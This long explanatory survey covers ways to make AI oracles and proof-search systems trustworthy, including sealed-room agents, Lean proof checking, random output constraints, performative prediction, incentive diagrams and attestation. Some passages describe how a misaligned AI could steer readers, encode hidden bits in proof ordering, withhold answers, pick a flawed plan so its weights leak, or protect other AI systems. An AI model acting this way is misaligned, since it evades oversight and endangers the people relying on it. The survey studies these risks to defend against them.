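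People see the oracle's answer before the outcome, so they may change the outcome. If investors buy the shares the oracle names, those shares could perform best because it named them. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer that would be best if the oracle said nothing is still best after the oracle gives its answer. The least suitable questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

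Some questions also need an experiment to score the answer. To find the most promising of several research projects, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did than the random one. The funder may judge the projects entirely subjectively, in which case the oracle would also gain from choosing projects that merely impress the funder.

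The two designs protect against different failures. The counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length, and the only protection is that its reward gives it no reason to manipulate the reader. If training has produced a system with some other aim, its published answers could serve that aim. The short list limits how much information even such a system can send in each answer, though the bits add up over many questions. Schroeder de Witt's objection about strategic senders also still applies.

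### An operator in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) apply the idea of an episode to an agent that can hold a whole conversation. They call the agent BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. "Myopic" means that it maximises only the reward from its current episode.

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. The computer has a formally verified operating system and no connection to the outside, and each episode has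 a time limit.

The agent cannot affect the world outside until the operator leaves. By then it has received all the reward it optimizes for, so no effect on the outside world can increase that reward. The operator is in the room to judge results that a program cannot score, such as the quality of an argument, and not as a safety measure.

But the agent acts on its beliefs, and it has to learn how its rewards arise. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a belief that would undo the design. The computer stores each reward in memory, and the agent might come to believe that the stored number is what counts. It could then try to trick the operator into doing something outside that would later lead somebody to change that memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits all the agent's experience as well as the correct one does. They conclude that good properties in a causal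 diagram do not guarantee that an agent in the situation it describes will behave well.

They try to solve this through the agent's initial beliefs. BoMAI considers many possible models of the world and acts on the most probable one. Before it has any evidence, BoMAI gives each model a probability proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses to predict events during an episode. Memory used between episodes doesn't count toward ℓ, so a model that represents the outside world as frozen until the door opens can have a smaller ℓ. If β is 1/2, a model whose ℓ is ten cells larger than another's starts out 1,024 times less probable, other things being equal.

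The safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which the current episode's rewards do not depend on anything outside that the agent's current actions have caused. It states that

P(from some episode onwards, the agent always uses a benign model) → 1 as β → 0.

With a severe enough penalty on memory, the agent will probably eventually lose any interest in the outside world. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does. The agent's models become accurate with experience, and a severe penalty eventually excludes those that need more memory than the perfect one. Any accurate model that remains is therefore benign.

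The assumption is plausible because describing a room and the world around it should take more memory than describing the room alone. The evidence for it is indirect. Cohen and colleagues found that, among programs that had scored above the median on a public set of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. They call this a proof of concept.

The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe, and until then the agent may act on a model that gives it a reason to influence the outside world. No one could build the agent as described, because it has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) still describes it as "not remotely tractable" and presents it as a guide for later, practical designs.

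The operator eventually leaves the room with the answer, and other people may act on it. Under the theorem, the agent will not choose its answer to influence what they do, but the effects may still be harmful. The agent also has an incentive to convince the operator, so its answers are correct only as far as the operator can recognise correctness. Cohen and colleagues do not regard this as a dangerous failure, because developers could discover it and adjust the system. Developers would find this harder if nobody could tell a convincing mistake from a correct answer.

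### Answers that need no trust

Someone who completely distrusts an oracle can still check some of its answers. If the oracle reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. The oracle's reasons for giving these factors do not affect whether they are right.

Sarma and Hay propose mathematics as a good area for such oracles. They treat computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas, as early oracles limited to one subject. These systems return results without proofs. Interactive theorem provers require far more work, but they build every result from axioms, so software can check each step. Sarma and Hay recommend connecting the two kinds of software. Their safety argument is that a more general AI system could exploit flaws in a mathematical component and use hard-to-verify answers to carry out a plan its user did not know about.

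Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for people. Examples include proofs of the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks them.

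For the proof search, the checker could serve as Gate. It would accept correct proofs and reject incorrect ones, whether the program that produced them was hostile or well-meaning. The mathematician would not have to trust the search about whether the theorem is true, however it found the proof.

### Seventeen million lines and one verdict

An extreme case came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The hypothesis, which also featured in Minsky's thought experiment, says that every point where the Riemann zeta function is zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of 1/2.

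Nobody could read 17 million lines in a day, yet a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They checked four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it.
2. The library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
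3. The library proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the library's theorem matches it.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

So people had to read only the statement and the definitions behind it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, notes that two files contain every claimed result and the other 175,185 files support them.

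Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker accepted the whole exported proof in about 28 minutes and another accepted it in just over three minutes. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The exported file is 61.6 gigabytes, or about 493 billion bits, and the verdict is one bit.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, which comes from the same company as the model that helped write the proof. This would matter more if his were the only checks, but many people have compiled the library themselves, and anyone with a large enough computer can download the exported file and repeat his checks.

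The verdict guarantees that the statement follows from the axioms if at least one checker that accepted the proof is sound and ran correctly. This assumption matters because Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. An error is very unlikely because it would have to get past every checker.

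### What the verdict leaves out

A checker confirms only that the formal statement is proved, so the accompanying text can still mislead a reader. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, examines a large release of AI-generated results from OpenAI. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code might have assumed so.

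The source files pose a different risk, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles. Malicious code in a library could interfere with the computer that checks it. The Lean and Mathlib communities avoided this by checking an exported version that contains only the steps of the proof and cannot run anything. This protects the verdict, but not the computers of people who compile the source without a sandbox.

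The search's choice among valid proofs can still carry a hidden message. For example, if 20 pairs of lemmas can each appear in either order, their ordering can encode 20 bits, and names and comments can encode much more. The proof will also influence mathematicians in the ordinary way, because they will study it for its ideas.

Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can avoid most of this. The gate could keep the proof and pass on only the verdict, so the search could not exploit its choice among valid proofs. For many other tasks, however, the user needs the text itself. An engineer who cannot see a machine's design, for example, has little use for a verdict that it meets its specification.

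### Asking for an answer that is hard to tamper with

*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposes a method for such cases. The user has a powerful optimizer that may secretly choose its outputs for a purpose of its own. The user can test whether an output is good enough and doesn't need the best one. Let S be the set of good enough outputs, and D the outputs in S that are dangerous because they also serve the optimizer's purpose. Fischer argues that D must be far smaller than S, because outputs that are highly optimized for a particular purpose are rare.

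The method adds a random requirement that each output has a 1 in m chance of meeting. The user picks a random function that gives every possible output a number from 0 to m − 1, and accepts only outputs whose number is 0. About |S|/m of the |S| good outputs remain, and the chance that any of the |D| dangerous outputs remains is at most |D|/m. The user should therefore choose m much larger than |D| but smaller than |S|.

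For example, suppose a trillion texts are acceptable and 1,000 of them are dangerous. If m is a billion, about 1,000 acceptable texts remain, and the chance that any dangerous one is among them is at most one in a million. The chance that no acceptable text remains is below one in a thousand. The optimizer needs more computation to find one of the remaining texts, but the user can check the extra requirement easily.

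Commenters described the optimizer's remaining freedom in bits. In this example, it could originally choose among a trillion acceptable texts, or about 40 bits. The requirement reduces this to about 1,000 texts, or 10 bits. If m is close to the number of acceptable texts, the optimizer has only about one text to choose from. *How to safely use an optimizer* points out that this is close to quantilization, an earlier proposal in which a system picks at random from its better options instead of taking the best.

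In practice nobody knows the size of S or D, so the user could start with a huge m and lower it until the optimizer answers. One commenter suggested doing this for mathematical proofs, so that after many failures the optimizer would return a proof that it had only a couple of bits of freedom in choosing. Fischer replied that this is dangerous if the optimizer can deliberately withhold answers until m is low enough for it to give a dangerous one. The user could compare several different optimizers, but this would not help if all the capable ones withheld answers in the same way. Fischer regards the method as a last resort and would prefer that nobody built such an optimizer.

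### Whether one bit can matter

Gwern objected in the comments that one bit could be enough. In Gwern's example, an oracle produces a plan for curing cancer that needs a database. Two products would do the job equally well, but one has a history of insecure default settings, and the oracle uses its single bit to choose that one. People inspect the plan, find nothing suspicious and carry it out, and the oracle's weights leak onto the internet.

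Another commenter answered that the choice of database is an especially important bit, whereas Fischer's method leaves the oracle a random one. If two acceptable texts remain, the oracle can choose between two complete, randomly selected plans, but it cannot change the detail it cares about most in either. Someone agreed in a further reply and added that measuring optimization in bits is subtler than it first appears.

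The reply is right about what one bit means, but it does not remove the danger. Suppose half of all acceptable plans use the insecure database. If a single plan were picked at random, the risk would be 50%. If random selection leaves two plans, the oracle can choose one that uses the insecure database unless both use the other database, so the risk rises to 75%. With ten plans left, it is about 99.9%. Fischer's guarantee does not apply because it requires dangerous outputs to be rare among acceptable ones, and here they make up half.

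Gwern objected more generally that security is difficult, so many ordinary plans are unsafe even if nobody has tampered with them. Fischer accepted that the method works only for goals that most acceptable outputs achieve without dangerous side effects. He still thought that removing deliberate selection by a superintelligent adversary was a large gain, because ordinary accidents and human attackers should be easier to deal with. In his view, the leak in the example would not happen if people ran the plan on a separate machine and kept the oracle's machine off the internet.

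The condition is easier to believe for a formal proof, because a proof that people only read can cause an accident in fewer ways than a plan they carry out. One commenter thought that asking for a formally verified proof might well be survivable, but that proofs alone would not give people decisive control over dangerous AI.

Even under the strictest limit on outputs, an oracle can still choose whether to answer. A commenter counted this choice as one bit per question, assuming that the system always delivers its results after a fixed time, so that the delay reveals nothing. That adds up to a kilobyte after 8,000 questions. Similarly, a proof search that returns only verdicts can report that it found no proof when it has one, and the mathematician's next question will depend on which theorems seem out of reach.

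## Influence on future inputs, and when it is instrumental

If the proof search runs every day, each answer affects what the mathematician asks next. A certifier would want to measure statistically how far the answers shift later questions. The certifier would also want to know whether the search selects answers because they cause that shift, which depends on what the search gains from it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

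*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies "performative" predictions, which influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default on a loan charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

Standard theory assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model. Write D(θ) for the distribution of the data once people use a model with settings θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss, or error score, on a data point z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

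PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

Developers rarely know D, so they usually retrain. They collect data while the current model is deployed, fit a new model to that data, deploy it and repeat. A model is performatively stable if retraining produces the same model.

Suppose the owner of a server forecasts how many jobs customers will submit each day and sets aside processors to match. Free processors attract customers, so a forecast of θ leads to 10 + 0.5θ jobs on average. With squared loss, the best forecast for a batch of data is its average. A forecast of 0 brings in 10 jobs, so the first retraining raises the forecast to 10. That forecast brings in 15 jobs, the next brings in 17.5, and the forecasts approach 20, where the forecast equals the average number of jobs.

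Perdomo and colleagues prove when retraining settles down like this. The data are ε-sensitive if changing the settings by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance. The loss has two relevant constants: its slope changes at a rate of at most β as the settings or the data change, and it curves upwards in the settings at a rate of at least γ. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

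ε < γ/β.

In the server example, β and γ are both 2, so the limit is 1, and ε is 0.5. If each forecast job instead attracted 1.5 more, retraining would give 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing without bound. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it brings about, but a different model might bring about data that are easier to predict. In an example from the same paper, a feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts an event with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25. When X is 1, it predicts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The model with the lowest performative risk has θ = 1/3. When X is 1, it predicts 83%, which raises the true probability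 only to 77%. Its forecast is wrong, but its expected loss is about 0.183, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model, because the exaggerated forecast moves the true probability further from 1/2.

Retraining fits the forecaster to data that have already arrived, so shifting the data cannot lower the loss it minimises. A procedure that minimises performative risk directly will shift the data, and even predict wrongly, whenever this lowers the loss. Two developers could therefore use the same loss function on the same problem and only one get a forecaster that steers the data. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions on the loss, the distance between the two kinds of solution is at most proportional to ε, so the difference is small when people respond only weakly to the forecasts.

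*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its weights. This is more realistic for neural networks, since people respond to what a model predicts, and two networks with different weights can make the same predictions.

### Learners that shifted their own inputs

A developer may not know which of these problems a training procedure is solving. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can score better by learning its users' tastes or by changing the users to make their clicks easier to predict. An incentive to change the users is "hidden" if the learning algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it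 would.

Two tests were made simple enough that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive revealed to it. In the first, a learner forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. The learner can therefore reduce its later error by accepting a larger error now.

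The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and takes 1 from the next. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its present reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it gives up reward now to improve its later situation.

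Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and frequent replacement, learners often failed the tests, although the loss and the reward had not changed. Learners that cooperate leave themselves in a better position, so they score higher at the next comparison and the method copies them.

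Some populations failed even when the comparison came after every step, which leaves no time for an investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method picks up a correlation between cooperation and high rewards, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. A control experiment with Q-learning supports this explanation. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each move's value and has no outer round of selection, yet it cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it mostly repeats its last move, its estimates rest mainly on the reward of 0 for continued cooperation and the reward of −0.5 for continued defection.

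These results matter for a certificate because designers often rely on short horizons. Suppose the proof search is scored each day only on that day's theorem, but its operators run 20 versions and, at the end of each month, keep the ones that proved the most theorems. A version whose answers happened to attract easy questions would be more likely to be kept, and as with Thompson's evolved circuit, this would not require any planning.

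Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners among several copies of the environment, so each learner continues from the state another left. If there are more learners than steps between comparisons, none returns to a copy in time to benefit from its own earlier actions. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners, except in small populations with very frequent comparisons, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

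The remedy did not work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. There, users become more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top, and they visit more often if they already like that topic. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. The simulation was built so that some shift would always occur, but population-based training caused more of it than ordinary training in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level it caused less, so a test on a weak model could have given false reassurance about a strong one.

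Comparing forecasts with outcomes would not reveal the problem either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find predictors that shape their data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. The server forecast is a simple case. If the owner predicts 20 jobs and then receives 20 on average, the forecast looks perfect, although it caused half of the jobs.

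### Drawing what a system gains

Researchers have used causal influence diagrams to separate steering from side effects. Such a diagram has one node for the system's decision, one for its score (called its utility), and others for relevant facts. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision shows what the system can observe when it decides.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. They compare the system's expected score under its best decision with its expected score when one variable, X, takes the value it would have had under some other decision and everything else the decision affects stays the same. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if these scores differ whichever of the best policies it follows.

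A small recommender shows how this works. It can show sports posts or political posts. The user starts out calm and clicks on 40% of sports posts in any mood. Political posts make the user angry, and an angry user clicks on 60% of them, while a calm user would click on only 30%. The relevant arrows are:

- posts → opinion → clicks
- posts → clicks

The recommender gets its highest click rate, 60%, by showing political posts. If it still showed political posts but the user stayed as calm as after sports posts, the rate would fall to 30%. So the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. Suppose instead that users click on 60% of political posts whatever their mood. The recommender still shows political posts, and they still make people angry, but the anger is now a side effect because it no longer affects the click rate. The diagram therefore no longer has an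 arrow from opinion to clicks.

Everitt and colleagues prove that some choice of numbers for a diagram creates such an incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the score. A certifier who knows which arrows exist can therefore rule out an incentive when there is no such path, without knowing any of the probabilities. The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

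In a causal diagram, the path from the proof search's answer to tomorrow's question continues to the score only if the score includes later theorems, as a month's total would. Cohen and colleagues' sealed room relies on the same idea. Krueger and colleagues' experiments show how such a diagram can be wrong. The designers drew a score for the present step, but population-based training in effect selected on a later one.

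Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the recommender by the number of clicks that a separately trained model of the original user predicts, instead of the number of real clicks. The system would still look for posts that the user would like, but changing the user's opinion would no longer raise its score. The click model must predict what the original user would do, without the effects of posts read since then. One way to achieve this is to train it on how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw it alone. This removes the incentive to change people's opinions, but the posts could still change them by accident.

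### Would it act differently if its actions did something else?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers an experimental test for purpose. It defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug an engineer designed for that pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the engineer would have made a larger plug, but the rock would be the same size.

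Their main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. It also switches if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. Both changes show that the mouse chooses its direction for the sake of the cheese.

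Researchers could run the same experiment on a recommender, at least in simulation, by changing how users' opinions respond to posts, letting the system retrain, and seeing whether its recommendations change. If the recommendations did change, the system would be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

The result depends on what counts as the system. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would keep switching the cooler on in cold weather. If its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, they count the training process of a typical reinforcement learner as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer adapts. A certifier who tested only the finished program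 could therefore miss steering that training had built into it. The boundary is less clear for language models, because their behaviour can change without further training when a prompt describes new consequences of their actions.

Kenton and colleagues used their method to question the recommender redesign. Developers usually build a click model from records of past users, who had already reacted to recommended posts. If users started reacting differently, the click model would change, and so would the recommender trained on it. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, even though the diagram has no path through the user's changed opinion. Everitt and colleagues probably had a different kind of click model in mind, but their diagram fits both. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a diagram is reliable only if no part of it other than the decisions adapts to changes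 in other parts.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem about systems made of several parts. In a common design, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic's score depends only on accuracy. A diagram that treats the critic as the only decision-maker shows no incentive to influence the world, yet the two together do influence it to get reward. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies two agents here, so the criterion for a single agent does not apply. Treating the pair as a single agent reveals the incentive. A certificate for an accurate predictor therefore does not extend to a system that acts on its predictions.

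*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the procedure for requiring a modeller to label some variables as "mechanisms", which determine how other variables behave, without defining what makes a variable a mechanism. Essentially the same causal model can contain an agent or not, depending on how the modeller writes it. The procedure also assumes that some variables represent agents' utilities, and it is theoretical rather than practical. For certification, it is at present mainly useful for suggesting which experiments to run.

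### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Developers could try to train a system that has no purposes, instead of testing a finished system for them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but does not pursue goals in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system could serve, for example, as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an AI agent's next action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

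The 2025 proposal contains no equations. Its central claim is that the training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power brings the system closer to that solution and makes it both safer and more accurate. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, users could ask for predictions about an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no influence. Such forecasts, like those of Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, may be wrong once people read them.

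Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, supply the mathematics. Their Predictor, Q, receives a statement y and a context x and returns the probability that y is true. Its target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where Dₙ is a fixed set of data and P₀ is the prior, a weighting of possible causal explanations chosen before seeing the data. The training objective J is zero when Q equals Pₙ and positive for every other predictor. A proof search can choose among many valid proofs, but each question to the Predictor has exactly one right answer. A perfectly trained Predictor would therefore have no freedom to pick an answer for its effects.

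The data need special preparation. Most text would enter as a record that somebody said something, for instance that the Flat Earth Society's website made a claim in 2025. The Predictor has to estimate the probability of a separate statement, that the claim is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, including text in which people threaten or deceive each other, whereas the Predictor would treat such text as evidence about the people who wrote it.

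Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in the objective, the updates or the choice of which saved version to keep may reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. If developers later observe those effects, they may add them to the data for a future training run, but not the current one. This rules out the failure in Krueger and colleagues' tests, where learners trained on, or competed over, results that their own actions had shaped. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that the Predictor can still forecast how an action would change the world, but causing the change does not improve its training score.

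Its forecasts can nevertheless be performative. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat releasing a forecast as an action whose effects the Predictor can estimate. A released value q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

which means that q is still the Predictor's estimate once it takes the release into account. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and an 80% chance otherwise, because depositors panic. Then 10% and 80% are both consistent. The ordinary program around the Predictor, called the scaffold, has to choose between them, using explicit rules that people can audit. If no value is consistent, it can release the one that comes closest. The forecast still influences the bank, but the choice now happens in code that people can read.

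Bengio and colleagues also formally define a predictor as consequence-invariant if it gives the same answers after any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the forecasts influence its direction. Swapping up and down is such a relabelling. If an invariant predictor pushed the number up from 3 towards 5, it would also have to push it down from −3 towards −5, so it could not steer the number to 5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

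They prove that the target Pₙ is invariant. A partly trained predictor almost certainly is not, because its errors will be lopsided, so they require only that the training process be invariant. They acknowledge that this is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour. A certifier would have to inspect the training itself and how the company chooses its products, because the rules forbid using the results of deployment to choose the next predictors. For example, a company would break the rules if it dropped predictors whose forecasts had displeased its customers.

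### From the training setup to the trained system

Diagrams and objectives describe what training rewards, but a network can earn those rewards for more than one reason. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal describes systems that learn a goal which produces the intended behaviour throughout training and testing, but different behaviour afterwards. A capable predictor might contain a process with its own aim, which gives accurate answers only while accuracy serves that aim. An ordinary language model might also pick up human drives from the text it imitates. *AI Safety* suggests this may explain why some AI systems broke safety rules to protect other AI systems, since this served no goal a user had given them.

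Bengio and colleagues address the worry about imitation by using the labelled data and by not starting from an existing language model. This depends on training favouring explanations based on facts over explanations based on what people tend to say. They argue that facts are the simpler explanation, since one fact can account for many people's statements, but they present this as an assumption for experiments to check. They also list requirements for the labelling process but don't give a working method.

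Their answer about hidden aims is a theorem. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm above a threshold. At any step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

We sort all possible predictors into bands by their loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when a network starts from random settings. C is the most that training can multiply the fraction within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

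Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many mutually consistent false reports of safety, which random errors would almost never produce. They expect C to be modest because consequence-invariant training contains no signal favouring such errors. The bound applies whether a dangerous predictor's errors come from a hidden aim or from ordinary inaccuracy.

The inequality is simple, so the argument depends on the sizes of C and R, and nobody has measured either for a real system. Their sizes matter most in the bands with very low loss, which contain the predictors people would want to use. Bengio and colleagues argue that coordinated deception adds significantly to the loss in these bands, because each false report moves the predictor away from Pₙ. A doubter could reply that a few false reports on crucial questions would add very little to the total loss,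 and that predictors with hidden aims might be common among the most capable ones. Neither side has experiments that would settle this.

The theorem also does not cover harms that a single ordinary mistake could cause. Influencing the mathematician's next question might take only one well-chosen answer, so even a very small C × R would not certify that the Predictor never does this.

The design offers some further evidence about hidden aims. When the Predictor reasons at length, it proposes intermediate statements and gives each a probability, so people can inspect the argument. A hidden aim would have to show up in these statements or produce a consistent pattern of errors. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might encode beliefs that it cannot express in words, and that the general problem of determining what a model knows remains unsolved.

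They also exclude misuse, groups of interacting predictors, and agents built around the Predictor. The last exclusion is large because an agent that uses the Predictor as its guardrail is still an agent, just as the actor was still an agent when it followed the critic's advice. *AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI and safety checks on the whole system as complementary.

In October 2026, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues raised a broader doubt in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. Their main theorem concerns an AI that gives the same public advice to an attacker and a defender whose interests are directly opposed. Anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can easily work out the attacker's, so the AI cannot fully help the defender in every such game without also fully helping the attacker. The theorem does not concern hidden aims or containment.

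In the discussion afterwards, Mattsson and colleagues question Scientist AI. They ask whether such an oracle could be the only one of its kind, since building one would suggest that others could be built. They also ask why a highly capable system would not act in the world directly or try to change its own containment. Bengio and colleagues answer that a Predictor without preferences would have no reason to do either. This answer depends on their argument that training produces no preferences, and it does not address other groups, who might build predictors under looser rules.

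Mattsson and colleagues' remaining question applies even to an oracle with no aims. If its advice lets the defender sabotage the attacker, the two have switched roles. The next time either asks for help, the oracle will be advising on a conflict that its earlier answer changed.

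## From a proved model to the machine that runs

A formal proof concerns a mathematical model of a system, not the system itself. Suppose somebody proves, in a model of the rented server, that the proof search sends nothing to the network. The theorem would remain true even if the company that owns the server loaded a different program by mistake.

*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) uses examples from verified operating systems and network protocols to explain the gap between a proved model and the machine that runs. It calls a statement deductive if it follows from axioms and concerns a model, and inductive if it rests on observation and concerns the world. "This server leaks nothing" is inductive, so a proof alone cannot establish it. An attack on the machine also cannot refute a proof about the model. For example, Rowhammer violates the usual assumption that a memory cell changes only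 when a program writes to it, but a theorem about a model with that assumption still holds.

### Where the model and the machine can differ

The table lists the typical assumptions behind a theorem about the proof search. Firmware is software stored inside chips and devices that runs before the operating system starts and often keeps running underneath it.

| Gap | Assumption | Possible failure |
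|---|---|---|
| Specification | The proved rule is the one people wanted | The rule applies to nothing, as in Moon and Varshney's document agent |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code does | A compiler bug changes the program |
| Firmware | Built-in software leaves the machine in the expected state | A network card runs faulty code of its own |
| Hardware | The chips behave as the model describes | Rowhammer flips a bit |
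| Configuration | The settings match those in the theorem | Somebody turns on interrupts, which seL4's information-flow proof excludes |
| Operators | Nobody with access changes the system | An administrator installs a newer, unverified search |

Whoever deploys the system can control its configuration but cannot make the hardware match its documentation. A third kind of assumption concerns the attacker. For instance, one proof that ARM processors keep programs apart applies only if the attacker cannot measure time. Murray and van Oorschot warn that researchers can make a proof succeed simply by assuming a weaker attacker.

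The assumptions can be hard even to find. The model behind the ARM proof is about 7,000 lines long. It uses a single unknown constant for every result that ARM's manual leaves unspecified, so one could prove in the model that an instruction always returns the same unspecified value, which is not true of real chips. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that this weakens the isolation proof, but finding the problem required a close reading of the definitions. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

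The seL4 kernel also shows that a proof can miss a real leak. Researchers finished its information-flow proof in November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work. They warned that the theorem might still hold even if a processor had extra registers that the kernel never read and failed to clear between partitions. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the type of processor the proof covered. The kernel left a small piece of processor state uncleared, and one partition could in principle have used it to signal to another. The model omitted this state because the kernel never used it. The researchers then turned to a fuller model of the processor to prove that they had not missed anything similar.

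A proof can still save an evaluator a lot of work. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 verification, said the proof's main benefit was removing 7,500 lines of C from the places where an attacker or reviewer has to look. But nobody knows how to measure a proof's value when one of its assumptions fails. An operator who needs interrupts cannot use seL4's information-flow theorem, even if leaks through interrupts do not matter to them. A weaker theorem would probably suit this operator, but someone would have to state and prove it.

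### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software it is running. It helps with the last two gaps in the table, because it lets someone outside the server detect a changed program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how it works for AI models. Applied to the proof search, the steps would be:

1. The certifier approves a version of the software and records its hash.
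2. As the server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the start-up code, the operating system and the search program.
3. The hardware signs these hashes with a private key.
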